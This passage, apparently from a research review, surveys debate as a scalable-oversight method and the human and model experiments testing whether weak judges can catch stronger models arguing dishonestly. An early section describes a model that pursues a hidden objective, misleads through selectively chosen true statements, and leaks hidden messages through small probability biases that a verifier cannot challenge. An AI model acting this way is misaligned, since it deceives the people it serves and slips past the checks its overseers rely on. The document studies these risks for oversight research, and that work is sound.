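A more practical reply is that a debater can argue from past accuracy. Suppose the model's first choice was right in 600 of 1,000 earlier documents, while the word that was easiest to defend was right in 250. A judge can verify these figures without understanding how the model chooses words. This requires many similar cases with known answers, which exist for next words and some diagnoses but not for a new scientific question. The record also supports the answer without explaining why "however" is correct, and any explanation the model adds may be false.

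### True statements chosen to mislead

An explanation can also mislead its reader even when every step is correct. Imagine a model that has learned to favour one manufacturer of infusion pumps. It correctly advises adding potassium to the drip, and all five steps of its explanation are true. But all its examples come from hospitals that use this manufacturer's pumps and had good results. The reader gets the right answer, but also an unjustified belief that these pumps are better. In a debate, Bob would have no reason to object, because he wins only by changing the verdict, and the verdict is right.

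Holland and colleagues describe this as a model with two objectives. The task objective $\Phi$ is what the protocol rewards, such as winning the debate. The latent objective $\Psi$ is some other effect of the conversation. The model chooses the strategy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi + \lambda \Psi] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Phi] \ge \gamma$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight it gives the latent objective and $\gamma$ is the level of success it has to maintain. Whenever many different arguments would win, the model is free to choose among them for other reasons.

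They demonstrate this with doubly-efficient debate, where small errors in Alice's probabilities don't affect who wins. She can use this tolerance to reveal information unrelated to the question. Suppose the accurate figure is always 50%, and she reports 51% to signal one hidden message or 49% to signal another. If the rules tolerate errors of that size, Bob can't win a challenge to any single report. But after 10,000 rounds, someone who counted whether there were more ones or zeros would identify the message about 98% of the time. Each round reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In their analysis, the amount disclosed rises with the square of the bias.

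This formal result concerns how much information the transcript contains. It doesn't show that a judge would notice the message, let alone believe something false because of it, so the result is much narrower than the worry about misleading explanations. Holland and colleagues cite separate work in which language models manipulated beliefs by selecting evidence, without making directly false claims.

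Their countermeasure is to let the cross-examiner compare Alice's reports over many rounds. One report of 51% is unremarkable, but hundreds of reports that are all slightly too high form a pattern that Bob can challenge. The check adds work for the verifier. It also limits only persistent biases of this kind and doesn't guarantee that the transcript contains no other hidden messages.

For someone who only wants to know whether an explanation is correct, this objection is less serious than the problem of obfuscated arguments. But even a perfect check of correctness won't show why the model selected those facts, and this matters to a reader who relies on the explanation for anything beyond the original question.

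### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime pessimist about AI alignment, debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the new organisation Resolution, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by taking turns to state beliefs the other might reject, and held a hand high or low to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said that superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people, was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed scalable oversight in depth.

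Yudkowsky's opening claim is about institutions as well as methods, so a better protocol wouldn't be enough to refute it. A company could have a protocol with a valid proof and still choose poor judges, or decide that the repetitions the proof requires are too expensive and skip them.

Irving's optimism depends partly on the human judge. In their 2025 sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, argue that debate would solve outer alignment (giving a model the right training objective) if developers also had three things: guarantees that training explores enough strategies, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Even with a complete answer to Barnes and Christiano, developers would therefore still have to show that the people judging the debate are reliable.

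One idea for dealing with unreliable judges is to assume only that people are usually right about the kinds of question they normally meet. A protocol would then return "uncertain" whenever a debate led to very different questions, which would prevent some confident mistakes. But if debates on the questions where people most need a model's advice nearly always lead to unfamiliar ones, the protocol would rarely give an answer, and developers would be tempted to use a less cautious method.

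## Does debate help when the judge cannot see the evidence?

The proofs about debate treat the human judge's answers as the truth. Experiments are needed to test whether debate helps actual people, who misread things and lose patience. Many early experiments used short stories, because a researcher can make anyone a non-expert on a story by not letting them read it. This creates an almost pure information gap, since the judge lacks only the text.

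### The reading task

The questions come from *QuALITY* (2021), a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. To get questions that nobody could answer by skimming or searching for a keyword, *QuALITY* gave five people 45 seconds with each text. A question counts as hard if most of the five got it wrong. Readers with unlimited time answer 89% of the hard questions correctly.

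Debate experiments usually keep two of each question's four options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. The judge either can read the story for a few minutes at most or never sees it and must rely on the passages that debaters quote.

One question is about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is the same except that the recipients are bounty hunters. The writer assigned the wrong answer quoted a real line, in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and argued that this is typical of bounty hunters. Someone who hasn't read the story can't tell that it never mentions bounty hunters. The opposing writer pointed this out and quoted another line, in which the ship explains that its masters only want to question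 and examine the passengers.

### Short written arguments

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for the right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for a wrong answer because wrong answers are harder to defend.

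The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and whatever else the experiment gave them. Three people judged each question. For about half of the questions, hurried readers had often chosen the wrong option and careful readers had also named it as the most tempting one. On these questions the judges scored as follows:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% |
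| Story and quotations | 73.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.7% |

The quotations helped, but adding the arguments to them gave no further help. On the other questions, accuracy was also about 3 to 5 points lower with the arguments than with the quotations alone. Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear benefit.

Their main explanation is that the two arguments were written independently, so the judge read two confident cases and neither writer had pointed out what was wrong with the other's. Mistrust of the arguments may also have contributed. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some of them after finding them misleading. Judges who reported reading the quotations were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

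In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) let the writers answer each other by adding a counter-argument to each original argument. They also chose better judges, keeping the best 16 of 32 people from a pilot. Judges had up to five minutes per judgement and could abstain. After the second turn, judges who saw the arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Judges who saw the story and the quotations from both turns, but not the arguments, were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%.

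The researchers then changed the payments so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, up from 60%. Wrong answers fell to about 13% with or without the arguments. No difference between judges who saw arguments and judges who didn't was statistically significant. The experiment had too few judges to rule out a small benefit, though the results slightly favored judges who didn't see arguments.

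Poor writing doesn't seem to be the reason. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments, and those for right and wrong answers both averaged more than 7 out of 10. Most counter-arguments responded directly to the argument they opposed. The researchers suspect that some questions were the problem. A question about a story's mood, for example, may have two defensible answers, one better than the other, so the writer arguing for the better answer can't show that the other is false.

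### Debates between people

In the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge could not read the story. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted verbatim quotations so that the judge knew they were real. The judge could question the debaters after each round and decided when to end the debate.

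The researchers compared debate with assigned consultancy, in which a single adviser could write and quote twice as much per round as each debater. They also ran both methods with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers. People judged all 413 sessions.

| | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Human debaters or adviser | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 as debaters or adviser | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

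The 10-point gain with human debaters was the first positive result on this task. It is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison with consultancy wasn't perfectly controlled. The researchers began collecting data in February 2023 but didn't add consultancy until June, and the participants changed over those months.

Human advisers who had to defend a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 argued for wrong answers so unconvincingly that judges were correct more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Its high score as a consultant therefore reflects unconvincing deception more than good advice. In debates, it quoted about a third as much as people did, and about a third of what it quoted was repetition.

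Michael and colleagues also read the sessions in which the judge chose the wrong answer. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence from the story. The judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side in 38% and stopped too early in 33% (a debate could have more than one fault). In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong answer, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

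Michael and colleagues take this as a reason for optimism about stronger models. Better debaters would miss less evidence, while better advisers would hide it more skilfully, so they expect debate to improve as consultancy gets worse. But the percentages are based on few cases. At 84% accuracy, 154 debates contain about 25 mistakes, and 46% of them is about 11 debates. Dishonest debaters would also become more skilled, as the researchers acknowledge, and their experiment can't show which side would gain more.

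### Debates between models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether debate helps judges who cannot see the evidence. Their debaters were language models, which let them vary the debaters' skill and run many more debates. Each debate lasted three rounds. Debaters wrote up to 150 words per round and consultants up to 300, so that every judge read about the same amount. A program checked whether each quotation matched the story, and judges were told to trust only quotations that did.

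To make the arguments more persuasive, the researchers used best-of-16 sampling for both debaters and consultants. The debater or consultant wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model, which had no access to the story, picked the one that seemed most likely to convince a judge.

In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The researchers had chosen them from 30 recruits based on how much they agreed with one another and how good their explanations were, without using the correct answers. The study also used models as judges.

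| Judge | No help | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges were also right more often with debate than with consultancy at every level of confidence the researchers examined. When the researchers kept only debate judgements made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and 94% of those answers were right. These results are for debates that people read as finished transcripts. Letting the judge question the debaters between rounds did not change accuracy.

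The errors resembled those in the human debates. In 67% of the debates where the judge chose the wrong answer, the honest model had chosen its quotations poorly. In 74% of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters, made from a few models with different amounts of sampling and revision. They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. These ratings depend only on which debater the judge picks, so calculating them doesn't require knowing the right answers.

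The researchers then used the right answers to calculate two further ratings for each debater, $E_C$ when it defended the correct answer and $E_I$ when it defended the incorrect one. If a model debates a copy of itself, these ratings predict that the judge will be right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_I - E_C)/400}}$$

The judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between the two ratings, so persuasion training that raised both equally would not change it. The judge would be right 64% of the time with a gap of 100 points and 76% of the time with a gap of 200 points.

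The gap between debate and consultancy grew as the debaters became more persuasive. On a separate set of 400 questions, a model judge was right more often when the debaters had higher overall ratings. In consultancy, optimising the consultant made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest start out bad at defending wrong answers, so choosing among 16 attempts helps them more when they defend a wrong answer than when they defend a right one. In a debate, the honest side can also choose among 16 attempts to expose the wrong answer.

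This is the best evidence here for the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The evidence from human judges is less clear-cut. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were less accurate with two less persuasive debaters, as expected, but their accuracy was almost the same with both, even though one debater was rated much higher than the other. People and models apparently differ in what persuades them. Choosing among ready-made arguments also applies much weaker pressure than training a model on judges' verdicts.

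### Why did the later experiments succeed?

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | What debate was compared with | With debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | Same quotations, no arguments | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Up to 5 minutes | Same quotations, no arguments | 72.2% | 74.8% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | Assigned consultancy | 84% | 74% |
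| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations only | Assigned consultancy | 88% | 78% |

Michael and colleagues give three reasons why they found a benefit where Parrish and colleagues had not. Their debates had no fixed end, so debaters had to expect a reply to any lie. Their judges could ask questions. The judges also couldn't skim the story, so they had to pay attention to the debaters.

The first two reasons look weaker after the experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which debates had a fixed length and worked just as well when the judge asked no questions. Their model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weakest got considerably worse with more. Human judges may make better use of a third round, but the number of turns can't be the whole explanation.

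Verified quotations don't explain why debate failed in some studies and worked in others, because the writers in the early studies also had to select their quotations directly from the story. The judges in the later studies depended more on the quotations because they saw nothing else of the story, whereas a judge given five minutes with the story can look for the answer independently.

Debater skill probably mattered. Experienced university debaters are used to attacking an opponent's case, and the model debaters had 16 attempts at every argument. But the repeated attempts weren't essential, because Khan and colleagues found debate better than consultancy in a first trial with an ordinary GPT-4 and no repeated attempts. Michael and colleagues had found no difference with GPT-4. Different prompts, judges or questions could explain why the two results differ.

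The incentives for judges also differed. In the one-turn experiment, workers earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a right answer, and they typically finished in under a minute when they had arguments to read. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour and ranked them by a score that rewarded accurate probabilities. Careless judging plausibly explains part of the first null result. It explains the second less convincingly, because those judges were selected, had more time and lost money for confident mistakes.

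The comparisons differ even more. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the relevant quotations from both sides. The later experiments tested whether two opposing debaters are better than one adviser who may be lying. The answer to the first question can be no and the answer to the second yes without contradiction.

### How weak is the baseline?

Assigned consultancy is easy to beat because the adviser defends the wrong answer half the time. Let $r$ be the share of questions on which the adviser defends the right answer, $h$ the judge's accuracy on those questions, and $d$ the judge's accuracy on the rest. The judge's overall accuracy is then

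$$r h + (1 - r) d$$

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, $d$ was 60% with human advisers. With $r = 0.5$ and an overall accuracy of 74%, $h$ comes to about 88%. Now suppose the adviser chose its own answer and was right 90% of the time. If $h$ and $d$ stayed the same, the judge's accuracy would be

$$0.9 \times 0.88 + 0.1 \times 0.60 \approx 85\%$$

This is slightly better than the 84% for debate, even though the adviser is no more honest and the judge is no more skilled. In practice $h$ and $d$ would change, because a judge who knew the adviser was usually right would trust it more.

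In Khan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it could read the story. A person who accepted its answers would probably have done better than the human judges, who got 88% right after reading a debate. These experiments therefore give an ordinary user of an honest model no reason to hold a debate on questions like these.

Researchers who worry about deception can reasonably reply that the 92.5% doesn't apply if the model decides to mislead its user, whereas the judges in these debates reached 88% even though one debater always defended a falsehood. On these figures, debate is the better choice for someone who expects the model to defend a wrong answer more than about 12% of the time. But debate's 10-point gain over assigned consultancy doesn't show how much it would help people who use today's models.

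### Better evidence or better judgement?

Debate might help a judge evaluate arguments, or it might just bring the right passage to the judge's attention. Khan and colleagues tested debates in which debaters could only quote, only argue, or do both. Their model judge was most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments helped the dishonest side and lowered accuracy, much as it seemed to for the crowdworkers in 2022. The judge did worst with arguments alone, because a dishonest debater could make things up.

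Human judges seem to have worked in a similar way. In a survey that 16 of the 21 judges completed, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Poorly chosen quotations were also the most common fault in the debates that judges got wrong. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having two motivated debaters search a long text, one for each answer, because an opponent can quote the inconvenient passages that a single dishonest adviser would leave out.

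Some evidence suggests that debate does more than select passages for the judge. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human advisers revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters revealed 3.5%, yet judges did better with debate. The researchers think a claim becomes more credible when an opponent could have refuted it and didn't, even if nobody quotes anything to support it. But the adviser chose passages to suit one answer and the debaters chose them to suit both, so the choice of passages could still explain the difference. Testing this properly would require human judges who can't read the story and who see the same debaters' quotations with and without the arguments.

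People often need help finding the right passage in a long text. For example, if a model summarises 2,000 pages of company records for a lawyer, the lawyer can usually understand a relevant page once someone points it out. A debate between two models that have read all the records might work about as well in this case as it does with stories.

### Why expert explanations are different

A person checking a model's expert explanation more often lacks expertise than access to the evidence. No quotation from the patient's chart would settle whether step 3 of the potassium explanation is true. A debater could quote a textbook, but the opponent could quote another true sentence from the same book, about how the kidneys normally control potassium. The layperson would then need some medical knowledge to see which quotation bears on step 3.

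Judges rarely need training to understand the evidence in questions about stories. For example, a judge who reads that the ship's masters want to examine the passengers can see that the bounty hunters are made up. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply when debaters and judges differ in reasoning skill. In preliminary trials where judges could see the evidence, Khan and colleagues found that debate didn't help weaker model judges.

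Many expert explanations rely on evidence the judge hasn't seen and knowledge the judge may not have. For example, when a model cites a published theorem as if it were stronger than it is, an opponent can quote the original wording to a judge who would never have looked it up. The judge must still understand the theorem's conditions well enough to see that the model's argument doesn't meet them.

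## Does debate help when the judge sees everything but lacks the skill?

A non-expert reading an expert's explanation can usually see the whole argument but still can't tell whether it is right. Researchers can imitate this situation by showing a weak judge the full question while stronger models argue about the answer. The judges in the experiments below were all language models, which cost less than people and are available at many skill levels.

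### Early results with nothing hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, with 128 questions from each. In three sets, only the debaters could read a text that helped answer the question. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These covered school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, exam questions from many subjects, GPQA's graduate-level science, and college questions with images. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

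Debate beat assigned consultancy, but that is a weak baseline. It is harder to beat direct answering, where the judge simply answers the question without help. On the text questions with nothing hidden, debate did so for only one judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
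| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn anything from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Debate produced a small gain for one of the middle judges and a null result for the other.

When nothing was hidden, debate did not beat open consultancy either. The strongest judge was about equally accurate with both methods, and weaker judges did worse with debate. Judges were far more likely to notice that the stronger model had chosen a wrong answer if an opponent argued against it, but the opponent also talked some judges out of right answers. The model chose correctly on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, so losing one point of accuracy on the questions it got right cancels a gain of about five points on those it got wrong.

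Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were about formal logic, and in eleven of these the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use the objection. Asking judges to reason before their verdict either made no difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better arguments from the debaters. They point out that developers train models to answer questions much more than to judge debates, so some practice at judging might help.

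### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, returned to this setting with stronger models and a different kind of debate:

1. A proposer writes a solution to a problem.
2. A critic, which is another copy of the same model, reads the solution and declares whether it agrees.
3. Both make two rounds of speeches, without changing sides.
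4. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

The critic can agree with the proposer, and both win if the solution is right and the critic said so. The baseline is open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic.

The problems were 976 competition programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. The researchers knew the right verdict because they could run hidden tests on the programs and compare each proposed grid with the correct one.

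| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems solved alone (proposer / judge) | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points |
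| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. The last two results are close to zero, though a gain of 3 to 5 points could have gone undetected.

The critic helped mostly by making judges accept fewer wrong solutions than they did after consultancy. In the first row, about 26% of the proposer's programs were wrong. The judge accepted roughly three in five of these after consultancy and one in three after debate, while rejecting correct programs about equally often in both. Elasky and colleagues care most about wrongly accepted solutions because they want to use the verdicts for training, where accepting a wrong answer rewards bad reasoning.

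Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, was too strict when it saw only the puzzle and the solution. It rejected a correct solution in 21% of all puzzles. With the critic, this fell to about 1%, but even after a full debate the model accepted nearly half of the wrong solutions.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

To explain why two pairs gained nothing, Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims.

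They tested the critic's advantage by comparing its agree-or-disagree decisions with the verdicts of a judge who saw only the problem and the solution. In the three pairs that gained, the critic had a clearly higher macro-F1 than the judge. In the other two pairs, the gpt-oss critic scored slightly below its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points ahead. All five critics were better at checking solutions than at producing them. This is a common argument for using critics, but it doesn't explain why only three pairs gained.

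The researchers had Claude Opus review samples of correct verdicts to find out whether judges checked the critic's claims. Opus recorded whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing a program on a particular input. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of the reviewed verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate. For Qwen3-4B, the figure fell from 67% to 53%. The three judges that gained from debate stayed at 88% or higher with both methods. No person has checked Opus's labels, but a consistent bias in them wouldn't explain such a large drop for one judge.

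In one of the programming tasks, a program has to build a tree whose node sizes add up to a given total, where a node's size counts itself and every node below it. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the proposer's program would also accept a total of 3. On its own, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement, found that they worked, and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out that there was a minimum total, the judge checked again with three nodes and a total of 3, and rejected the program.

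In the other task, a gpt-oss program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of 0. The critic named this input. The judge then wrote a table in which the program had a special rule for 0, although no such rule existed, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. As in the 2024 logic debates, the judge had a correct objection available but didn't use it.

Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. The same two pairs failed both conditions, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more. The three pairs that gained were also the most capable, so the two conditions may just be signs of capability.

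### What happens with a better judge

The researchers then changed the judge but kept the same Qwen3.5-122B solutions and speeches. They also tried the simpler instructions, which no longer told the judge to distrust the proposer or look for its own counterexample.

| Judge | Instructions | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
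| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

The scores after debate barely changed, while the scores after consultancy rose. About half of debate's original 14-point lead therefore came from instructions that had made the smaller judge score lower after consultancy. In some of the failures that prompted this test, the judge had reported nonexistent bugs in correct programs.

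The larger judge did nearly as well with consultancy as the smaller judge did with debate, so someone who trusts the larger model could let it judge and skip the debate. The main reason to keep a weaker judge is distrust of the stronger model, but here the critic was a copy of that model and nobody had instructed it to mislead. The judges that gained from debate scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. If they mostly adopted the critic's verdicts, a dishonest critic might have misled them just as easily.

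### One critique was enough

Elasky and colleagues also ran debates in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. For the three pairs that gained from debate, macro-F1 did not differ significantly from that of a full debate, and the judge reached the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases. With the larger Qwen pair, the estimated cost for all the programming tasks fell from $58 to $21.

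The critic's benefit doesn't come only from giving the judge more text. When the judge read two independent consultants instead of one, macro-F1 didn't rise significantly for the larger Qwen pair and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller pair. Each consultant defended its own solution, so neither reviewed the other's.

In theory, longer debates use their many turns to narrow a long argument down to something small enough to check. An input on which a program fails is already that small, so the result doesn't refute the theory. Elasky and colleagues add that rebuttals might still be useful for training debaters, but they didn't test this.

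### Letting the models change their minds

In a debate, a model that notices its own mistake still has to defend its answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the models concede. Two different models answer a question and explain their answers. Each then reads the other's argument, identifies the premise or step they disagree on, and keeps its answer or switches to the other model's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. The judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

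Jiang and colleagues took questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines. They kept only questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right, which left 620 cases across two pairs of models. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, were much weaker than these models.

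| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate, with each model defending its first answer | 49.2% |
| Judge reads both models' independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| First answer of the stronger model, without a judge | 64.6% |

One of the two models was always right, so a judge choosing between them at random would have been right half the time. Debate did no better than chance, and worse than having the judge read two independently written arguments. Always trusting the stronger model would have worked best, although a user wouldn't necessarily know which model that was.

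The researchers therefore repeated the test on samples in which each model was right about half the time, so always trusting the same model would give about 50% accuracy. Averaged over the twelve combinations of models, judges and question sets, disagreement resolution reached about 59% and debate about 42%. Discussion helped the models find the right answer on average, but when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 discussed questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the final answer was right only 34 to 36% of the time.

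The judge contributed very little. Let $P_{\text{right}}$ be the share of questions on which the models agree on the right answer, $P_{\text{split}}$ the share on which they never agree, and $q$ the judge's accuracy on the latter. If the judge always accepts an agreed answer, its accuracy is

$$P_{\text{right}} + q\,P_{\text{split}}$$

When the models agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. This suggests that the judge, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a verifier, verified almost nothing. The models failed to agree in at most 4% of cases, so with such a judge even a perfect $q$ could add no more than 4 points.

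Both models may settle on the same wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. A judge without the skill to check the answer won't notice. The method also assumes that the models are honest and aim to find the truth. It may suit someone who uses today's models for difficult questions, but it offers little protection against models that mislead, the case debate was designed for.

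Debate did relatively better with stronger judges. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the weakest judges were 6.3 points more accurate with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the two stronger groups were about 3 points more accurate with debate. This fits the finding that a judge must be able to check an objection to benefit from it.

### A little checking can make things worse

In a small 2026 experiment, giving judges a way to check claims made them less accurate at first. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one honest and one dishonest, debated 106 questions about invented countries. The debaters had descriptions of these countries and the judge did not, so the judge also faced an information gap. But the judge could ask another model, which had the descriptions, whether the text supported particular claims.

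| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure is based on 318 debates, or 39 when there were 20 questions. For the larger judge, a single question raised the number of dishonest wins from 6 to 28.

The experimenter read the debates that the judge got right without asking questions but wrong when it could ask them. The larger judge often asked about a claim by the honest debater that was true or nearly true, and the fact-checking model answered no. In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not any dispute, so the right answer was "not addressed". This kind of mistake accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new errors, and a better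 fact-checker might prevent it.

The smaller judge's problem is harder to fix, because choosing what to check takes some of the skill that the judge lacks. In about 80% of its new errors, it asked whether a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater was correct, was told yes, and concluded that the dishonest side had the better argument. A layperson could make the same mistake with the false potassium explanation by looking up whether these patients lose potassium in their urine. They do, but that doesn't show whether insulin makes the kidneys excrete it.

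This was one experiment with one family of models, and the smaller judge's increase after a single question could be chance. But it shows that a few accurate checks can mislead a judge who picks the wrong claims.

### Medicine, law and science

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) recommends testing a critic on a small sample with known verdicts before relying on it in a new field. The test measures whether the judge does better with the critic than alone, and includes reading some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Hidden tests supply the verdicts for programs, but experts would have to supply them in medicine. Clinicians needed 29 minutes per question for Adversarial MedQA, and at that rate 120 cases would take 58 hours. With 120 puzzles, the 95% confidence intervals for debate's advantage extended roughly 8 to 10 points in either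 direction, so a sample of this size would reliably reveal only a large benefit.

The answer key used to score judges must also be reliable. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges accepted 90% of the supposedly wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. They traced this to ambiguous tasks and faulty tests, which failed some programs that met the specification, so a judge who correctly accepted one of those programs was marked wrong. A later review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Medical questions carry a similar risk, as the unreliable ones in Adversarial MedQA showed.

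A correct answer key may not be enough to assess explanations. In pilot debates about mathematics problems with known final answers, models often reached the right number through steps that made no sense. In one case, the whole solution depended on an unproved claim about which sequence was optimal, and the critic accepted the claim without checking it. The same thing happened with Olympiad problems from the previous few months, so memorisation probably doesn't fully explain it. Elasky and colleagues now want to try rubrics that grade separate claims in the argument.

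How often critics invent flaws also depends on the task. In the main experiment, they objected to a correct solution in less than 2% of puzzle cases but in 3 to 11% of programming cases. Elasky and colleagues think this is because a false objection to a puzzle solution conflicts with the worked examples, while a false account of what a program does can look plausible to a judge who doesn't run it. For a layperson, judging a medical or legal argument is probably more like the programming task.

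How much a critic can help a reader who lacks expertise depends on whether the reader can check the objection. If a legal explanation relies on a case that a higher court has since overruled, a critic can say so and a layperson can look it up. If the critic says that the case doesn't apply because its facts were different, the reader has to know which differences matter in law. Anyone can confirm that a drug trial had no control group once a critic points it out, but it takes a specialist to judge whether the patients' other medication could explain the result.

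## Do human judges check the explanation or defer to the model?

A person who reaches the right verdict on a model's explanation may have checked it, or may have trusted a model that is usually right. The difference may not matter much in everyday use, but it matters for oversight because a judge who always trusts the model will never catch its mistakes.

In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with an unreliable model beat both the model and their own unaided scores:

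| | MMLU exam questions | Five-minute reading task |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

These are large gains for such a simple method, and the participants' notes suggest they questioned the model carefully. On MMLU, they asked for definitions and single facts before asking for help with the whole question. They also asked the model about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, and looked for contradictions.

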